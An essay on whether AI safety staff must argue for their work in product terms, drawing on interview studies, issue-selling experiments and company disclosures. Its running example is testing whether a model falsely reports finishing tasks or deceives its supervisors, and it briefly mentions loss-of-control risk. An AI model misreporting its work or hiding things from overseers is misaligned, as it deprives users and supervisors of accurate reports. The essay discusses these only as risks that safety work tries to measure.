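# Arguing for AI safety work in product terms: practical necessity or goal displacement

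## What the dispute is about and why safety teams need management's support

Companies that develop AI systems employ staff to find and reduce the harm those systems may do. These staff seldom control the budgets, computing power and release dates their work depends on. They have to ask managers for them, and they often argue that safety work will help the product through fewer failures, more trust from customers or a launch without setbacks. Instrumental framing means justifying safety work by its benefit to another goal, here the product, instead of by the harm it prevents. It uses product language, the terms management uses to judge products, such as quality, customer trust, launch dates, revenue and target metrics. The dispute is about whether safety staff can do without this language and, if they can't, how using it affects them.

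Suppose a safety team wants three engineers for two months to test whether a new model deceives its users, for instance by claiming to have finished a task it could not do. The team could tell management that people act on such reports, that a false one in a hospital may injure a patient, and that a model which misreports its work to users may also do so to the staff who supervise it. The team would ask on those grounds to run the tests before release, and to delay the release if the results were bad. Or the team could tell management that business customers will hand long tasks to the model only if they can rely on its account of what it did, that false reports lead to complaints and cancelled contracts, and that a lower rate of false reports would look good in the launch announcement. The engineers and their first week of work would be the same in both cases.

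Companies do present such work in the second way. OpenAI's 2025 launch post for GPT-5 included a section headed "Building a more robust, reliable, and helpful model". TechInformed quoted the launch claim that, in conversations representative of real use, the rate of deception fell from 4.8% for the earlier model o3 to 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. But an announcement to customers is weak evidence of how the staff who measured deception had asked for time to do so.

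People can describe the same failure in safety terms or product terms because the line between safety and quality is unclear in systems that hold open-ended conversations. In Google's *The One with Parker Barnes, Felipe Tiengo Ferreira, and AI*, Ferreira, who worked on search ranking for a long time before moving to AI safety, asks whether a sycophantic model, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily, has a safety problem or a quality problem. He recalls that the boundary was much easier to draw in search.

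### The two positions

According to the necessity position, safety staff can gain resources and influence inside companies only by using product language. On this view, the managers who assign engineers and set launch dates are responsible for the product's results, so they weigh each request against others that promise to improve those results. Much of the harm that safety work prevents would fall on people outside the company, and prevented harm leaves no visible result to show managers. A team that talks only about harm therefore has little to justify delaying a launch, so it gets no engineers and its tests don't happen. *Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* (2026) similarly argues to design researchers that unless some of them pursue ethical principles and business value together, companies will continue to deploy too little of what the field produces.

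The displacement position holds that a safety team that argues in product terms will eventually replace its safety goal with the product goal. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Managers who paid for reliability ask about reliability at the next review. The team proposes more of what won approval last time, hires people who are good at it, and stops running tests that could only bring bad news before a launch. After a few years, its members may sincerely describe improving the product as safety work. This would be a case of goal displacement, in which people come to pursue a means instead of the goal for which they adopted it. The prospect is worrying because the team would look successful throughout, with more staff and better figures each quarter. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 empirical studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*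 and report a related warning from several of them, that heavy reliance on profit arguments may reduce the work to a branding exercise.

The two positions can both be true, because one is about what a safety team must do to get resources and the other is about what happens to the team afterwards. If product language is necessary and also displaces the safety goal, changing the team's wording won't solve the problem, and a remedy would have to change who holds authority. If neither position is true, staff could talk plainly about harm without losing much support, and those who preferred product language could use it without much risk to the safety goal.

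The positions also differ little over work that serves both ends. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card, its safety document for that model, that a training method called safe-completions improved safety and substantially increased overall helpfulness. The method trains the model to give the most helpful answer its safety policy allows, rather than to sort requests by the user's apparent intent. A manager and a safety researcher could both want that result for their own reasons. They are more likely to disagree over a test for deception that no customer would notice, or a finding that calls for delay.

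### Three senses of framing

The word "framing" runs together the words a team uses to others, the criteria by which it chooses projects, and the goal it holds.

In the example of the three engineers, the words are the ones in the memo to management. The criteria matter once management has granted the request and the team has time for only one of two sets of tests. One set covers the office tasks that make up most of what customers do with the model, and the other covers rare situations in which the model might hide something from its supervisors. The team will run the office tasks if it ranks projects by complaints avoided, but it may well run the other set if it ranks them by expected harm, even though no customer has asked for it. The goal becomes apparent when further work on deception would no longer benefit the product. Once customers no longer mind the deception that remains, a team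 that wants to prevent harm still has reasons to look for it, while one that only wants a good product has reasons to work on something else.

The dispute is about whether describing safety work in product terms also changes the team's criteria and goal. Defenders of the necessity position can regard product language as translation, where the team uses its own judgment to decide what to test and then explains the decision in terms its managers use. On the displacement view, the language also affects the work, because a manager who granted engineers to improve reliability can hold the team to that goal. A memo full of revenue and customer trust is compatible with either view.

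*Strategies for Designing Responsibly within a Capitalist Enterprise* shows how easily the argument shifts from the language used to present work to the criteria used to judge it. It proposes that conference reviewers value research that combines ethical outcomes with business value. Someone could accept that a memo needs product language and still reject that proposal.

Finding that a team uses product criteria does not settle the causal question either. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026) interviewed practitioners who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). Most participants very rarely reasoned from ethical values, and argued instead from legal standards, company policy or the business practices of their roles. They may have learned to think that way by speaking that way at work, but they may equally have arrived with those habits, or the company may have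 hired people who had them. Separating these explanations would require observing the same people over time or running an experiment. The literature has little of either. Of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments.

### Why safety staff have to persuade

A team with the power to order tests or hold back a release would have less need to argue for either. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) studied people who mostly lacked that power. They interviewed 25 employees, academics and consultants, 21 of whom had experience of responsible AI work. The other four worked in machine learning without that focus and gave an outside view. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, but many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The sample is therefore small and probably not typical, but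 it includes people from companies with about 6,000 to several hundred thousand employees.

Most interviewees found product teams friendly but had trouble with senior leaders, who gave them neither the authority to require changes nor the resources to make them. Morgan (the names are pseudonyms), a former engineer and ethics worker at a large company, said that sometimes no vice-president would speak up for a team that stood in the way of a launch. Siva, a director whose work depended heavily on automation, said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team. The researchers also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large firms. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company.

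Ali and colleagues call this decoupling, a gap between an organisation's stated policies or structures and what it does. A company may publish principles and employ people to apply them while its products go out much as before. Without authority, the staff who try to close the gap depend on allies, diplomacy and reputation, which is why the researchers call them "ethics entrepreneurs". The researchers identify three barriers to this work.

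One is the priority given to launches. Product managers controlled the money and time needed to follow an ethics recommendation, such as collecting a new dataset, relabelling an old one or running a fairness evaluation. Leaders set launch dates with investors' expectations in mind, and recommendations that threatened a date met resistance. Sam, who had left a large company for a non-profit, remembered pressure to get the product out but no hostility. Product teams often added to the pressure by consulting the ethics staff after training a model, when any substantial change had to be rushed to meet the deadline.

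Ethics is also hard to quantify, and these companies rely on metrics to make decisions. Interviewees described "North Star" metrics, the few figures, such as revenue or monthly users, that a company directs all its teams to improve and that managers use to judge individuals. James, a doctoral student, had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. To argue against raising engagement, he said, his team had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving its platform unrestricted than by slowing it down. He saw no evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company's default was to keep raising engagement. Ethics work itself also faced demands for numbers. When one interviewee recommended a fairness toolkit, engineers asked him whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

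The third barrier is frequent reorganisation, which undoes whatever persuasion has achieved. James had three bosses in three months, and with each change he lost knowledge of what others had already tried. Staff who rely on personal relationships also lose them when managers reorganise teams.

Under these conditions some interviewees turned to product language. Kate, a doctoral student who had held ethics-related roles at several companies, very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. Instead she told them, "I'm here to help you make a better product," which in her experience everyone could support. Her account is an example of framing in the first sense, but Ali and colleagues did not measure whether product language won more resources than other appeals, or track her choice of projects over time. The study is good evidence that responsible AI staff have to persuade,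 but it does not establish whether product language is the only way to do so, or whether it changes the people who use it.

Interviewees thought that raising objections could hurt their careers. One of them, Dave, had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to end up as an unprotected whistleblower. Someone in that position might talk about quality instead of harm because it is safer, whether or not it is more persuasive.

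A minority of interviewees described something closer to real authority. Their companies required impact assessments at the start of product development, and a committee had to approve any product that the assessment marked as a sensitive use. The necessity position is weaker where such a rule is enforced, because the product team has to deal with the objection however the safety staff word it. Deng and colleagues find more formal roles, review boards and compliance rules in studies published since 2023, so Ali and colleagues' account may be somewhat out of date. The shortage of support persists, though, as more than 120 of the 161 studies, including recent ones, report that companies often give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

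### Responsible AI teams and frontier safety teams

Ali and colleagues mainly interviewed people from companies' responsible AI teams, which work on fairness and transparency and on misuse and other harms of AI products. Frontier safety teams, at developers of the most capable models, work on severe misuse, loss of control and alignment, which is the problem of making a model pursue the aims its developers intend. One example is OpenAI's preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from the company's models. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI disputes this (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

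Most of the research is about responsible AI teams, so conclusions about frontier safety teams are inferences from it. Deng and colleagues list OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the organizations researchers should study next, and say it is unclear whether existing findings apply to developing large general-purpose models.

Some of the barriers seem to recur there. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, resigned in 2024, complaining that the company had put "shiny products" ahead of safety (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). In July 2026 the company merged its safety and research organisations under a new vice-president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). Both reports are about one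 company, and a merger with research could move a safety team either closer to decisions or further from them.

Many of the failures that responsible AI teams deal with appear in products already on sale, where customers may notice and complain. Severe misuse or loss of control might happen without such warning, and testing for it may not improve anything a customer can see. If so, a frontier safety team could easily justify less of its work in product terms than a responsible AI team could, and would have to drop more of it if it chose projects by that standard.

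## The argument that product language is necessary

The necessity position amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Safety staff lack authority over products and have to rely on managers.
2. Management allocates staff, computing power and time by product criteria.
3. Managers refuse requests that do not meet those criteria.
4. Safety staff can later use the influence they gain through product language for safety aims.

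If the first three premises are true, a team that talks only about harm gets very little support. The fourth is necessary because a company could give a team more influence for using product language and still be no safer, if the team could use that influence only to improve the product. The argument also has to rule out other ways of winning support, such as pointing to a legal duty. Otherwise it shows only that product language is useful.

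### How advocates argue

*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how staff make the case for this work. The researchers interviewed 22 people who considered themselves advocates of responsible AI. Sixteen worked for the same large technology company as two of the researchers, who relied on their good standing there to get candid answers. The other six worked elsewhere and described much the same problems. Eight of the 22 had responsible AI in their job descriptions, six did formal work on it as volunteers, such as training product teams, and eight raised it when it came up in their ordinary jobs. The researchers identified 21 strategies in 184 passages about advocacy, then merged them into 14 and matched those to five challenges.

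| Challenge | Strategies |
|---|---|
| People are unaware of responsible AI | Speak up when a relevant topic arises; use real examples, including past embarrassments; find the right audience and adapt to it |
| People do not see how it applies to their case | Show its business value; point to company policy and practice; build on existing beliefs, such as the importance of privacy |
| People see responsible AI and its advocates as opponents | Adopt the tone of a partner; stress shared goals; avoid the words "responsible AI"; talk through possible consequences |
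| Nobody is sure whether a product raises a concern | Gather views from people with different expertise; put the concern in a short, concrete document |
| Nobody is sure what to do about a concern | Accept small gains and compromises; draw on a network of colleagues |

Several of these strategies use product language. One advocate told product teams new to the review process, "I'm not here to block you," and promised to help them ship a more responsible product that would stand out. A second argued that users care how much thought goes into a product, and that this gives the company a market advantage. A third avoided the term "responsible AI" with product teams and talked about good user experience instead.

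People can avoid the term, though, and still discuss harm rather than the product. One advocate noticed that the vocabulary could provoke people into campaigning against the work. Instead of announcing a workshop on harms, the advocate would ask the group to imagine three things happening in a year's time and say how they could reduce the risk.

An advocate could carry out most of the 14 strategies without mentioning the product's success, so the word "only" in the necessity position is too strong as a description of what advocates do. Product language also does not guarantee that the listener will treat the argument as a business one. Early in their career, one participant worked with their managers on a business-oriented presentation for an executive, arguing that the company should care about responsible AI because its customers did. The executive took it as a claim that the company's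 technology was racist and rejected the whole premise.

### Whether safety staff lack authority

Most of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed lacked authority over products, but this varies between companies. One advocate in Duran and colleagues' study described a review committee that sets a minimum standard that products must meet before they ship. Another said that company policies reduced how much advocacy their team had to do. Deng and colleagues find formal rules in recent studies, including risk thresholds that a tool has to meet before the company deploys it. They add that boards with a role for outside experts are still rare and often lack clear authority.

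Many advocates who could invoke policy preferred not to while another strategy was available. One compared policy to a hammer, and thought it better to tap a nail gently until it held than to hit everything in sight. This may be partly because a policy can state what an AI system must achieve but seldom how a particular product should achieve it. Advocates need the product team's cooperation to work that out.

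Authority therefore limits the damage when persuasion fails, though it doesn't remove the need to persuade people. If a company enforces a minimum standard, a product still has to meet it even when the product team ignores an advocate. Product language may make the work there quicker and more pleasant, but safety depends on it less. The premise holds for many responsible AI staff, but would no longer hold for those whose company adopted such a standard.

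### Product criteria and refused requests

The claim that management allocates resources by product criteria has the broadest support of the four. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, companies often assign software engineers and data scientists to core model development first, and start-ups, focused on survival, leave even less room for responsible AI work. Even managers who do responsible AI work often put new staff into product development. One advocate told Duran and colleagues that leaders claimed to love responsible AI but gave it no weight in the company's objectives and key results, the targets it uses to judge work. Another said their boss responded to research proposals on inclusion or sustainability by asking how much carbon the research would remove.

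These criteria can change, however. Deng and colleagues cite recent studies in which good documentation for evaluating models had become part of some employees' performance targets. Staff at such a company can ask for time to write it without claiming that customers will benefit.

Practitioners in the reviewed studies named four things that could motivate companies to support this work: less effort, long-term profit and reputation, demand from customers and users, and compliance with existing or expected law. Many said that one of their main arguments to leaders was long-term profit, because responsible AI keeps customers' trust, strengthens the brand and avoids later legal costs. These are practitioners' beliefs about what persuades their companies, and a company may have to obey the law whatever the effect on its product. According to Deng and colleagues, appeals to regulation work particularly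 well in companies with established legal and compliance departments.

The findings on customer demand reveal more about the criteria themselves. In two of the reviewed studies, work on making AI systems explainable gained support once customers visibly wanted more transparent systems. Staff had a better argument because they could point to a customer who wanted the work. No choice of words could have created that demand, and staff whose work no customer has asked for cannot make the same argument.

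There is less evidence that managers refuse requests outside these criteria. Deng and colleagues report that leaders frequently push back when responsible AI work would cost money or delay a launch, but pushback is not always refusal. One advocate in *RAI Advocacy* spoke of "making resource requests and getting shut down over and over again". Yet this advocate knew how to talk to management. They described showing executives a table of 50 gaps, all marked red, on a crawl-walk-run scale that managers already used. When the executives asked for progress, the advocate could tell them how many people and how much time it would take. Duran and colleagues do not report the wording of the failed requests, so cost or bad timing may explain the refusals just as well as wording does.

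The premise is also ambiguous, because a request can fail to meet product criteria in its wording or in its substance. Delaying a launch has the same effect on the company however the memo describes it. If managers check what a request will do for the product, better wording helps only when the work does benefit the product and the team had failed to explain the benefit. If managers don't check, better wording can also win approval for work that doesn't benefit the product, but the team may later have to produce figures for a benefit that never existed. In the example of the three engineers, product language would help the office-task tests much more than the tests of rare situations.

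### What interviews can establish

Most of this evidence comes from people describing their own tactics. Interviews are a good way to learn which tactics exist, when and why people use them, and how the work burdens them. The advocates in *RAI Advocacy* were often exhausted by the work, and several doubted they could keep it up, which would be hard to learn from project records. Interviews can also disprove a general claim. For example, the account of the review committee disproves the claim that safety staff never have authority behind them.

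It is hard for an advocate to tell whether a tactic works, because they never see how the same meeting would have gone with a different argument. Suppose a manager grants the three engineers after reading a memo about cancelled contracts. The manager may have cared about the contracts, but may also have had engineers free that month or have just read about a rival's embarrassing failure. A memo about injured patients might have gotten the same answer. The advocate will probably remember that the memo about contracts succeeded and use that argument again.

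Successes are harder to interpret when participants choose their audience. One participant found working with people who did not care so draining that they came to concentrate on those who cared most. Success with that group is weak evidence of what would persuade the reluctant managers for whom product language is supposed to be necessary. A study of current employees is also likely to miss people who tried the same tactics, failed and left the industry.

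Duran and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may have misremembered events or presented themselves favourably, and they leave the effectiveness of the strategies to later research. They do call it effective to compare responsible AI with security and privacy when talking to product teams, but their evidence is again what advocates told them. They also note that they collected their data when the US political climate favoured responsible AI, and that advocacy may look different in another climate.

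A controlled experiment could present the same request to similar managers in different words and count the approvals. The studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed include only two controlled experiments of any kind, so while the literature gives good reason to believe that many advocates find product language helpful, it does not show how many requests would have failed without it.

### The claim that safety research improves the product

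Some company leaders would say that no rewording is needed, because safety research itself makes the product better. Anthropic is the clearest example. According to Fortune, its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it put too much emphasis on commercial products over safety. The company soon found what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls "synergies" between its safety work and building models that would appeal to businesses, which he said value trust and reliability.

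The company makes a similar case itself. In an information sheet for business customers, Anthropic lists reduced risk and competitive advantages among the benefits of its approach to safety, and promises that its safety measures make unintended behaviour less likely, which means "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines". On the page where Anthropic (2026) announced that it had filed for a stock-market listing, the site's description of the company mentions work on "reliable, interpretable, and steerable" AI systems. Both a customer and a researcher worried about losing control of a system may well want it to be reliable and easy to steer. TeamDay's *Inside Anthropic*, a summary of a conversation among the company's co-founders, is the most explicit, saying that safety research directly improves product quality.

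If that is true, product language describes the work accurately. A researcher who tells management that a project will make the model's reports more reliable is giving a real reason for doing it, even if they also have another. The third premise is then no obstacle, because the request meets product criteria in substance. The training method that OpenAI reported as improving both safety and helpfulness would be an example.

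It is less clear how much safety work the claim covers. Anthropic's information sheet quotes a product manager at GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, as saying that Claude stood out in GitLab's tests for its ability to limit "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors". This is better evidence than a slogan because GitLab, a customer, had compared several models. But Anthropic selected the quotation, and the manager also praised Claude's accuracy at writing code, so it is hard to tell how much safety research contributed to the favourable impression.

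Daniela Amodei, another co-founder, has argued that customers want AI that is capable but also reliable and safe. Celebs Over 50's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI* quotes her as saying, "No one says, 'We want a less safe product.'" She compared Anthropic's reports on its models' limits to a car company releasing crash-test studies. Her remark is plausible, but customers who would never ask for less safety may still be unwilling to pay more or wait longer for it. The comparison with cars also works best for harm to the customer, since the buyer of a car may be inside it when it crashes. A company that buys access to a model may not suffer at all if someone else uses that model for an attack.

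In its registration document for the listing, filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned that its brand, business and results could suffer if it fails to manage safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The company added that it may discover a model's capabilities only after release and then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. Safety work that finds such problems before release would save money.

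The same document describes safety commitments that restricted sales. Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic initially limited a model called Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its capabilities. The filing also describes how the US government moved to restrict its business with Anthropic after the company opposed mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company acknowledges new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. If that happened, a faster product schedule would leave less time for safety tests.

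Companies commonly list many risks in such filings, so these passages are weak evidence of how Anthropic makes decisions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the company wants to sound as normal as possible to investors and is playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, the filing may understate the conflict. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei himself has admitted the company struggles to balance safety with profits.

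The claim is therefore credible for work on failures that customers encounter, such as false reports or models that are easy to trick, but much less credible for a decision to withhold a model that customers would gladly buy. If the claim were both true of all safety work and obvious to managers, product managers would fund the work for their own reasons, and safety staff would have little persuading to do. Since many do have to persuade, either managers often fail to see the benefit, which good arguments could correct, or the benefit of much of the work is too small or distant to matter.

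### Whether influence carries over to safety aims

A safety team that has won support with product arguments could use that support for other work. Engineers who joined to reduce false reports can also look for deception that no customer would notice, and may be able to reuse some of their test software. Product managers who have found the team helpful may consult it earlier. The advocates in *RAI Advocacy* seem to expect something like this. One had heard colleagues worry about what "the RAI people" would think of a plan, and wanted the two sides to become allies instead of hiding from each other. Another hoped that a network of committed colleagues could bring in a budget.

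Duran and colleagues did not follow these efforts over time, however. They report no case in which an advocate gained a product team's trust with product arguments and later used that trust to get something the team did not want. Deng and colleagues describe one study, by Vaast, that interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners thought that AI ethics had come to be treated as a more important issue, but the change could have come from regulation or public attention rather than earlier product arguments.

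Some evidence suggests that influence does not carry over. Deng and colleagues' warning about profit arguments draws partly on studies by Metcalf and colleagues and by Mittal and colleagues, which describe companies adopting fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations, without addressing the underlying harms. Hadley and colleagues found that companies implemented ethical practices only where these suited their business incentives. Practitioners in many of the reviewed studies thought that profit arguments tended to produce superficial compliance more than real change. Much of this evidence again comes from interviews and has the same weakness as the testimony in favour of product language, since companies that respond only to profit might have done even less if staff had argued from harm.

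Avoiding ethical language may also make it harder to use later. Duran and colleagues cite research by Zanin, Bisel and Adame on how talk about ethics spreads at work. When people raise ethical issues regularly, their colleagues find it less awkward to do the same. An advocate who always talks about user experience doesn't encourage colleagues in this way, and may find few of them ready to support an argument based on harm when one is needed.

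The influence may also be easier to use for requesting tests than for delaying a launch. An advocate who has told a product team "I'm not here to block you" can later ask for another round of tests, and the team may agree because the last round was useful. But if those tests turn up a reason to delay the launch, the advocate has to break that promise, and the team may be slower to involve them next time.

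## Whether other arguments work as well

Under the necessity position, only product arguments persuade managers. This is false if managers also respond to a legal duty, an appeal to conscience or a rule against launching an untested product. Interviews with advocates don't settle whether they do. Management researchers have studied the question more directly for other causes that employees bring to their superiors, such as the environment and diversity. They call these efforts issue selling, and some of their studies compare different arguments.

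### What employees say and what they believe

Employees who care about a cause tend to argue for it in economic terms. *Crafting social issues at work* (Sonenshein, 2006) compared what people in an experiment said publicly about social issues with how they understood them privately. In public, they said more about benefits to the company and less about what was right. Rice Business' *How Employees Shape The Companies That Help Reshape Society* gives the example of a human resources manager who wants her company to recruit a diverse workforce to redress past discrimination. When she presents the idea to her superiors, she will probably argue that a diverse staff would reach more customers and raise sales.

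The gap between public and private language varied with the company's values and the speaker's power. People deliberately gave economic reasons in companies that put profit first, while people with more power spoke closer to what they thought. This fits the premise that safety staff reword their requests because they lack authority, and it suggests that a team that gained authority would use less product language. It also shows that people can argue from sales while believing something else for the length of an experiment, though this may not hold for a team that argues this way in memos for years.

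However, Sonenshein measured what people chose to say, not whether it persuaded anyone. The employees may have misjudged their managers. In a conference talk, *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?*, Mayer (2016) used the term "moral muteness" for people's reluctance to discuss right and wrong at work. If most employees expect managers to dismiss moral arguments, few will make them, so the expectation can survive even if it is false.

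### Moral arguments that fit the company's mission

Mayer and colleagues, including Ashford and Sonenshein, tested that expectation with three surveys and an experiment in *The money or the morals?* (2019). They counted an employee as successful if a manager had given time, money, other resources or attention to a social issue.

In the first survey, 141 working adults answered questions about times they had raised such an issue with management. In the American Psychological Association's press release, *Advocating for social issues at work more likely to succeed linking morality* (2019), Mayer says almost half of the participants had done this before, so the number of remembered cases may be closer to 70 than to 141. Rice Business' *How To Get Company Buy In For Your Cause* lists local charity, race and gender at work, and disaster relief among the issues. Moral language was associated with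 more success when employees had also presented the issue as fitting the organisation's values.

Next the researchers surveyed 88 employees and their managers. The employees reported how much they had appealed to values, made a business case or tied the argument to the company's mission. The managers rated how persuasive the employee had been and whether the organisation had acted. This design is better because the person judging the result hadn't made the argument. Moral language that fitted the mission again worked better than economic language or moral language that didn't fit it. Rice Business gives the example of a campaign for clean drinking water, which managers at a water utility are more likely to join than managers at a paper mill. Mayer thought a moral argument unrelated to the company's values might backfire, because it shows how little the issue has to do with the company's business.

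In the experiment, by contrast, the economic argument was more persuasive than the moral one. The researchers asked 170 adults to imagine that they were supervisors at a manufacturing company where an employee had proposed a green technology. The participants read economic and moral arguments for it and rated how persuasive the employee was. Mayer suggested that people judging a hypothetical case may fall back on their beliefs about how managers should decide, and that they think managers should always look at the bottom line.

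The last survey, of 305 pairs of employees and managers, examined why a moral argument might work. Managers reported how much time and money they had put into the issue and whether they would have felt guilty for not helping. The results suggested that moral arguments work through anticipated guilt rather than a wish to do good. On this account, an employee who cites the company's mission succeeds by making the manager feel obliged to help.

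Participants in the experiment all judged the same proposal, so the wording can explain the difference in their ratings, but they had no budget to spend and no superior to answer to. The surveys covered real requests, but the employees chose their own arguments. An employee may appeal to morality because she already knows that her manager cares, or when the request is easy to grant, and succeed for that reason. Managers who helped may also be more likely to say that they would have felt guilty otherwise. Mayer's explanation of the experiment does not fully remove the difficulty, because if ordinary people believe that managers should look at the bottom line, many real managers probably believe it too.

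The abstract's claim that moral language is "actually most influential" is therefore stronger than the four studies support. The advantage may also be small. A chart in Mayer's 2016 talk plots the arguments' effectiveness on an axis from 5 to 6, so the averages differ by less than a point. Still, the surveys are evidence against the claim that only economic arguments succeed. They also suggest that a moral argument needs to connect to something the company already claims to value.

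### Companies whose stated mission is safe AI

At a company that says it exists to develop AI safely, almost any request for safety work is connected to that purpose. A team that wants three engineers could write that the company promised to build models people can control, and that it should not release one that may deceive its supervisors. A manager who joined because of that promise might well feel guilty about refusing.

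A few practitioners have said that arguments of this kind worked. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, interviewed 16 people from 13 companies about what had led employers to invest more in responsible AI. One said that some people who cared deeply about AI safety could be persuaded to care about fairness too, if the argument was about long-term benefit to people rather than compliance. Another found it easier to raise the subject after the company rewrote its values to include a focus on users. A participant at a large company said that appealing to people's morals often worked.

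But supporting a charity or a disaster appeal, as in the surveys by Mayer and colleagues, seldom delays a company's main product. A safety test that could hold back a new model is a much bigger request. The manager could also reply that a delay would itself be bad for safety, because the company needs revenue and a leading model to pay for its safety research and to influence the rest of the industry. Both sides would then be appealing to the mission, so it could not settle the matter. And a manager who thinks the company is already more careful than its rivals may not feel guilty about refusing one more request.

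When Jan Leike left OpenAI, he complained that the company had put products ahead of safety, which suggests that a public commitment to safety does not guarantee support for safety work. Appeals to a company's mission probably work best where nobody disputes what the mission requires. For example, a promise to run particular tests before every release would leave a manager less room for interpretation than a general promise to be safe.

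### Legal duties, bad publicity and launch rules

Wang and colleagues held their interviews between July and September 2023. The participants knew how their companies set priorities for responsible AI or helped set them, and worked in fields such as finance, healthcare and entertainment. Their companies ranged from fewer than 100 employees to more than 50,000. Every participant mentioned fear of bad press as a motive, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance.

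Staff can point to bad press about other companies without waiting for an accident at their own. Several participants kept examples of such failures for meetings, and one said that "the most effective thing was pointing to failures of other companies". These examples show managers that things can go wrong even at a company that thinks it has them under control. They help less with a harm that has not yet happened anywhere. Publicity can also discourage the work. One participant's company worked on responsible AI but avoided talking about it or doing anything visible, because it feared journalists would criticise the attempt. At another company, public attention to generative AI (systems that produce text or images) made more people see the importance of responsible AI, but it gave even more momentum to the business side.

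Legal arguments can persuade managers before a law exists. A participant in finance said their company already followed stricter rules than the law required because it expected the law to change. Another said companies act voluntarily to show regulators that tougher requirements are unnecessary. But a participant at a different financial company saw a reason to do only what the law requires, since future rules might conflict with what the company had built.

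The law can also be an obstacle. Rules against collecting sensitive personal data may prevent a team from measuring whether a system treats groups unfairly, and one participant worked around this by collecting people's pronouns instead of their gender. Companies worry about lawsuits even when the claims are weak, because the other side may uncover embarrassing documents. A company's lawyers could object for the same reason to a safety team's proposal to look for deception in a model, since they would worry about a written finding of danger.

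Legal and publicity arguments may not be real alternatives to product language. One participant explained compliance by the billions a company might have to pay, and another doubted that any company would care much about responsible AI "until it starts hurting their wallets". Ten of the 16 said that the work came second to the product's usefulness and financial success. The necessity position is much easier to defend if product language includes every argument that mentions money, but it then amounts to little more than the claim that companies care about money.

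The two kinds of argument have different consequences later, even if a manager accepts both for financial reasons. Suppose the law requires tests for deception before release. A manager who funds three engineers only to avoid a fine still cannot drop the tests when customers stop complaining about false reports. A team that obtained the engineers by promising fewer complaints could lose them at that point. This matters for the displacement position because staff can appeal to a company's financial interests without making the product's success the standard for their work.

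An internal rule that blocks a launch until a committee approves it works in a similar way, and Ali and colleagues and Duran and colleagues interviewed some people who had such committees. Participants in Wang and colleagues' study mostly described weaker arrangements. "We try not to be a gate," one said of their team. "We try to be a steering wheel." One team persuaded product teams to delay deployment by a fixed number of weeks and show during that time that they were working on the problem. The product teams liked knowing when the delay would end, but a team can work hard for several weeks and still release a harmful product. Another participant offered to reduce the compliance paperwork for teams that took responsible AI seriously.

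Someone has to persuade a company's leaders to adopt a blocking rule, and the leaders can later weaken it. But the rule lets staff make their argument before a launch date is at stake, when it is easier for a manager to agree. A crisis may provide an opportunity to propose such a rule. One participant said that change usually begins when something bad happens, though the same person thought that responsible AI was becoming less fashionable. Five participants had found that resources were easier to get when the economy was good, and a rule adopted then might survive a downturn.

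These interviews have the same weakness as those with advocates, so they do not prove that citing bad press works better than a moral appeal, even though every participant mentioned it. Most participants also presented responsible AI as useful to the product. When a team wanted as much data as possible, one participant told them that people would share more with a system that explained itself. Practitioners evidently use several arguments together, so it is hard to credit a success to any one of them.

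### Requests that cost the company money

Much safety work promises some benefit to the product, but delaying a launch or withholding a model may bring none. Rode, Heinz and colleagues (2021), in *How to encourage business professionals to adopt sustainable practices?*, tested how business arguments affect decisions of that kind. They recruited 210 people who had a job or their own business, most of them in the United Kingdom. Just over half were managers with authority over staff, budgets or purchasing, according to the researchers' account in INSEAD Knowledge's *Encouraging Sustainability*.

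The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group saw videos and arguments that protecting the environment is good for business, another saw material about companies' responsibility to society and nature, and the control group saw neither. All three groups then answered questions about their intention to promote sustainability at work and said whether they would approve investments at an imaginary company. The investments differed in cost, benefit to the company's reputation and benefit to the environment.

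The answers suggest that these professionals thought the business case would engage companies better. Yet it did not strengthen their intention to act, or make them more willing to approve investments that would help the company's finances and reputation. People who had seen the business case were less favourable than both other groups towards costly investments with no benefit to reputation. The researchers think the business case may crowd out other motives, so that people consider only the financial result. They recommend combining it with the argument from responsibility, and being open about cases where the two conflict.

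This may also help explain why Mayer and colleagues found the economic argument more persuasive. Their participants rated an employee's persuasiveness, whereas those in Rode and colleagues' study also made investment decisions. People may think an argument is the kind that convinces managers without being any more willing to act on it themselves. Both experiments used imaginary companies, though, and neither studied people who had heard the same argument for months.

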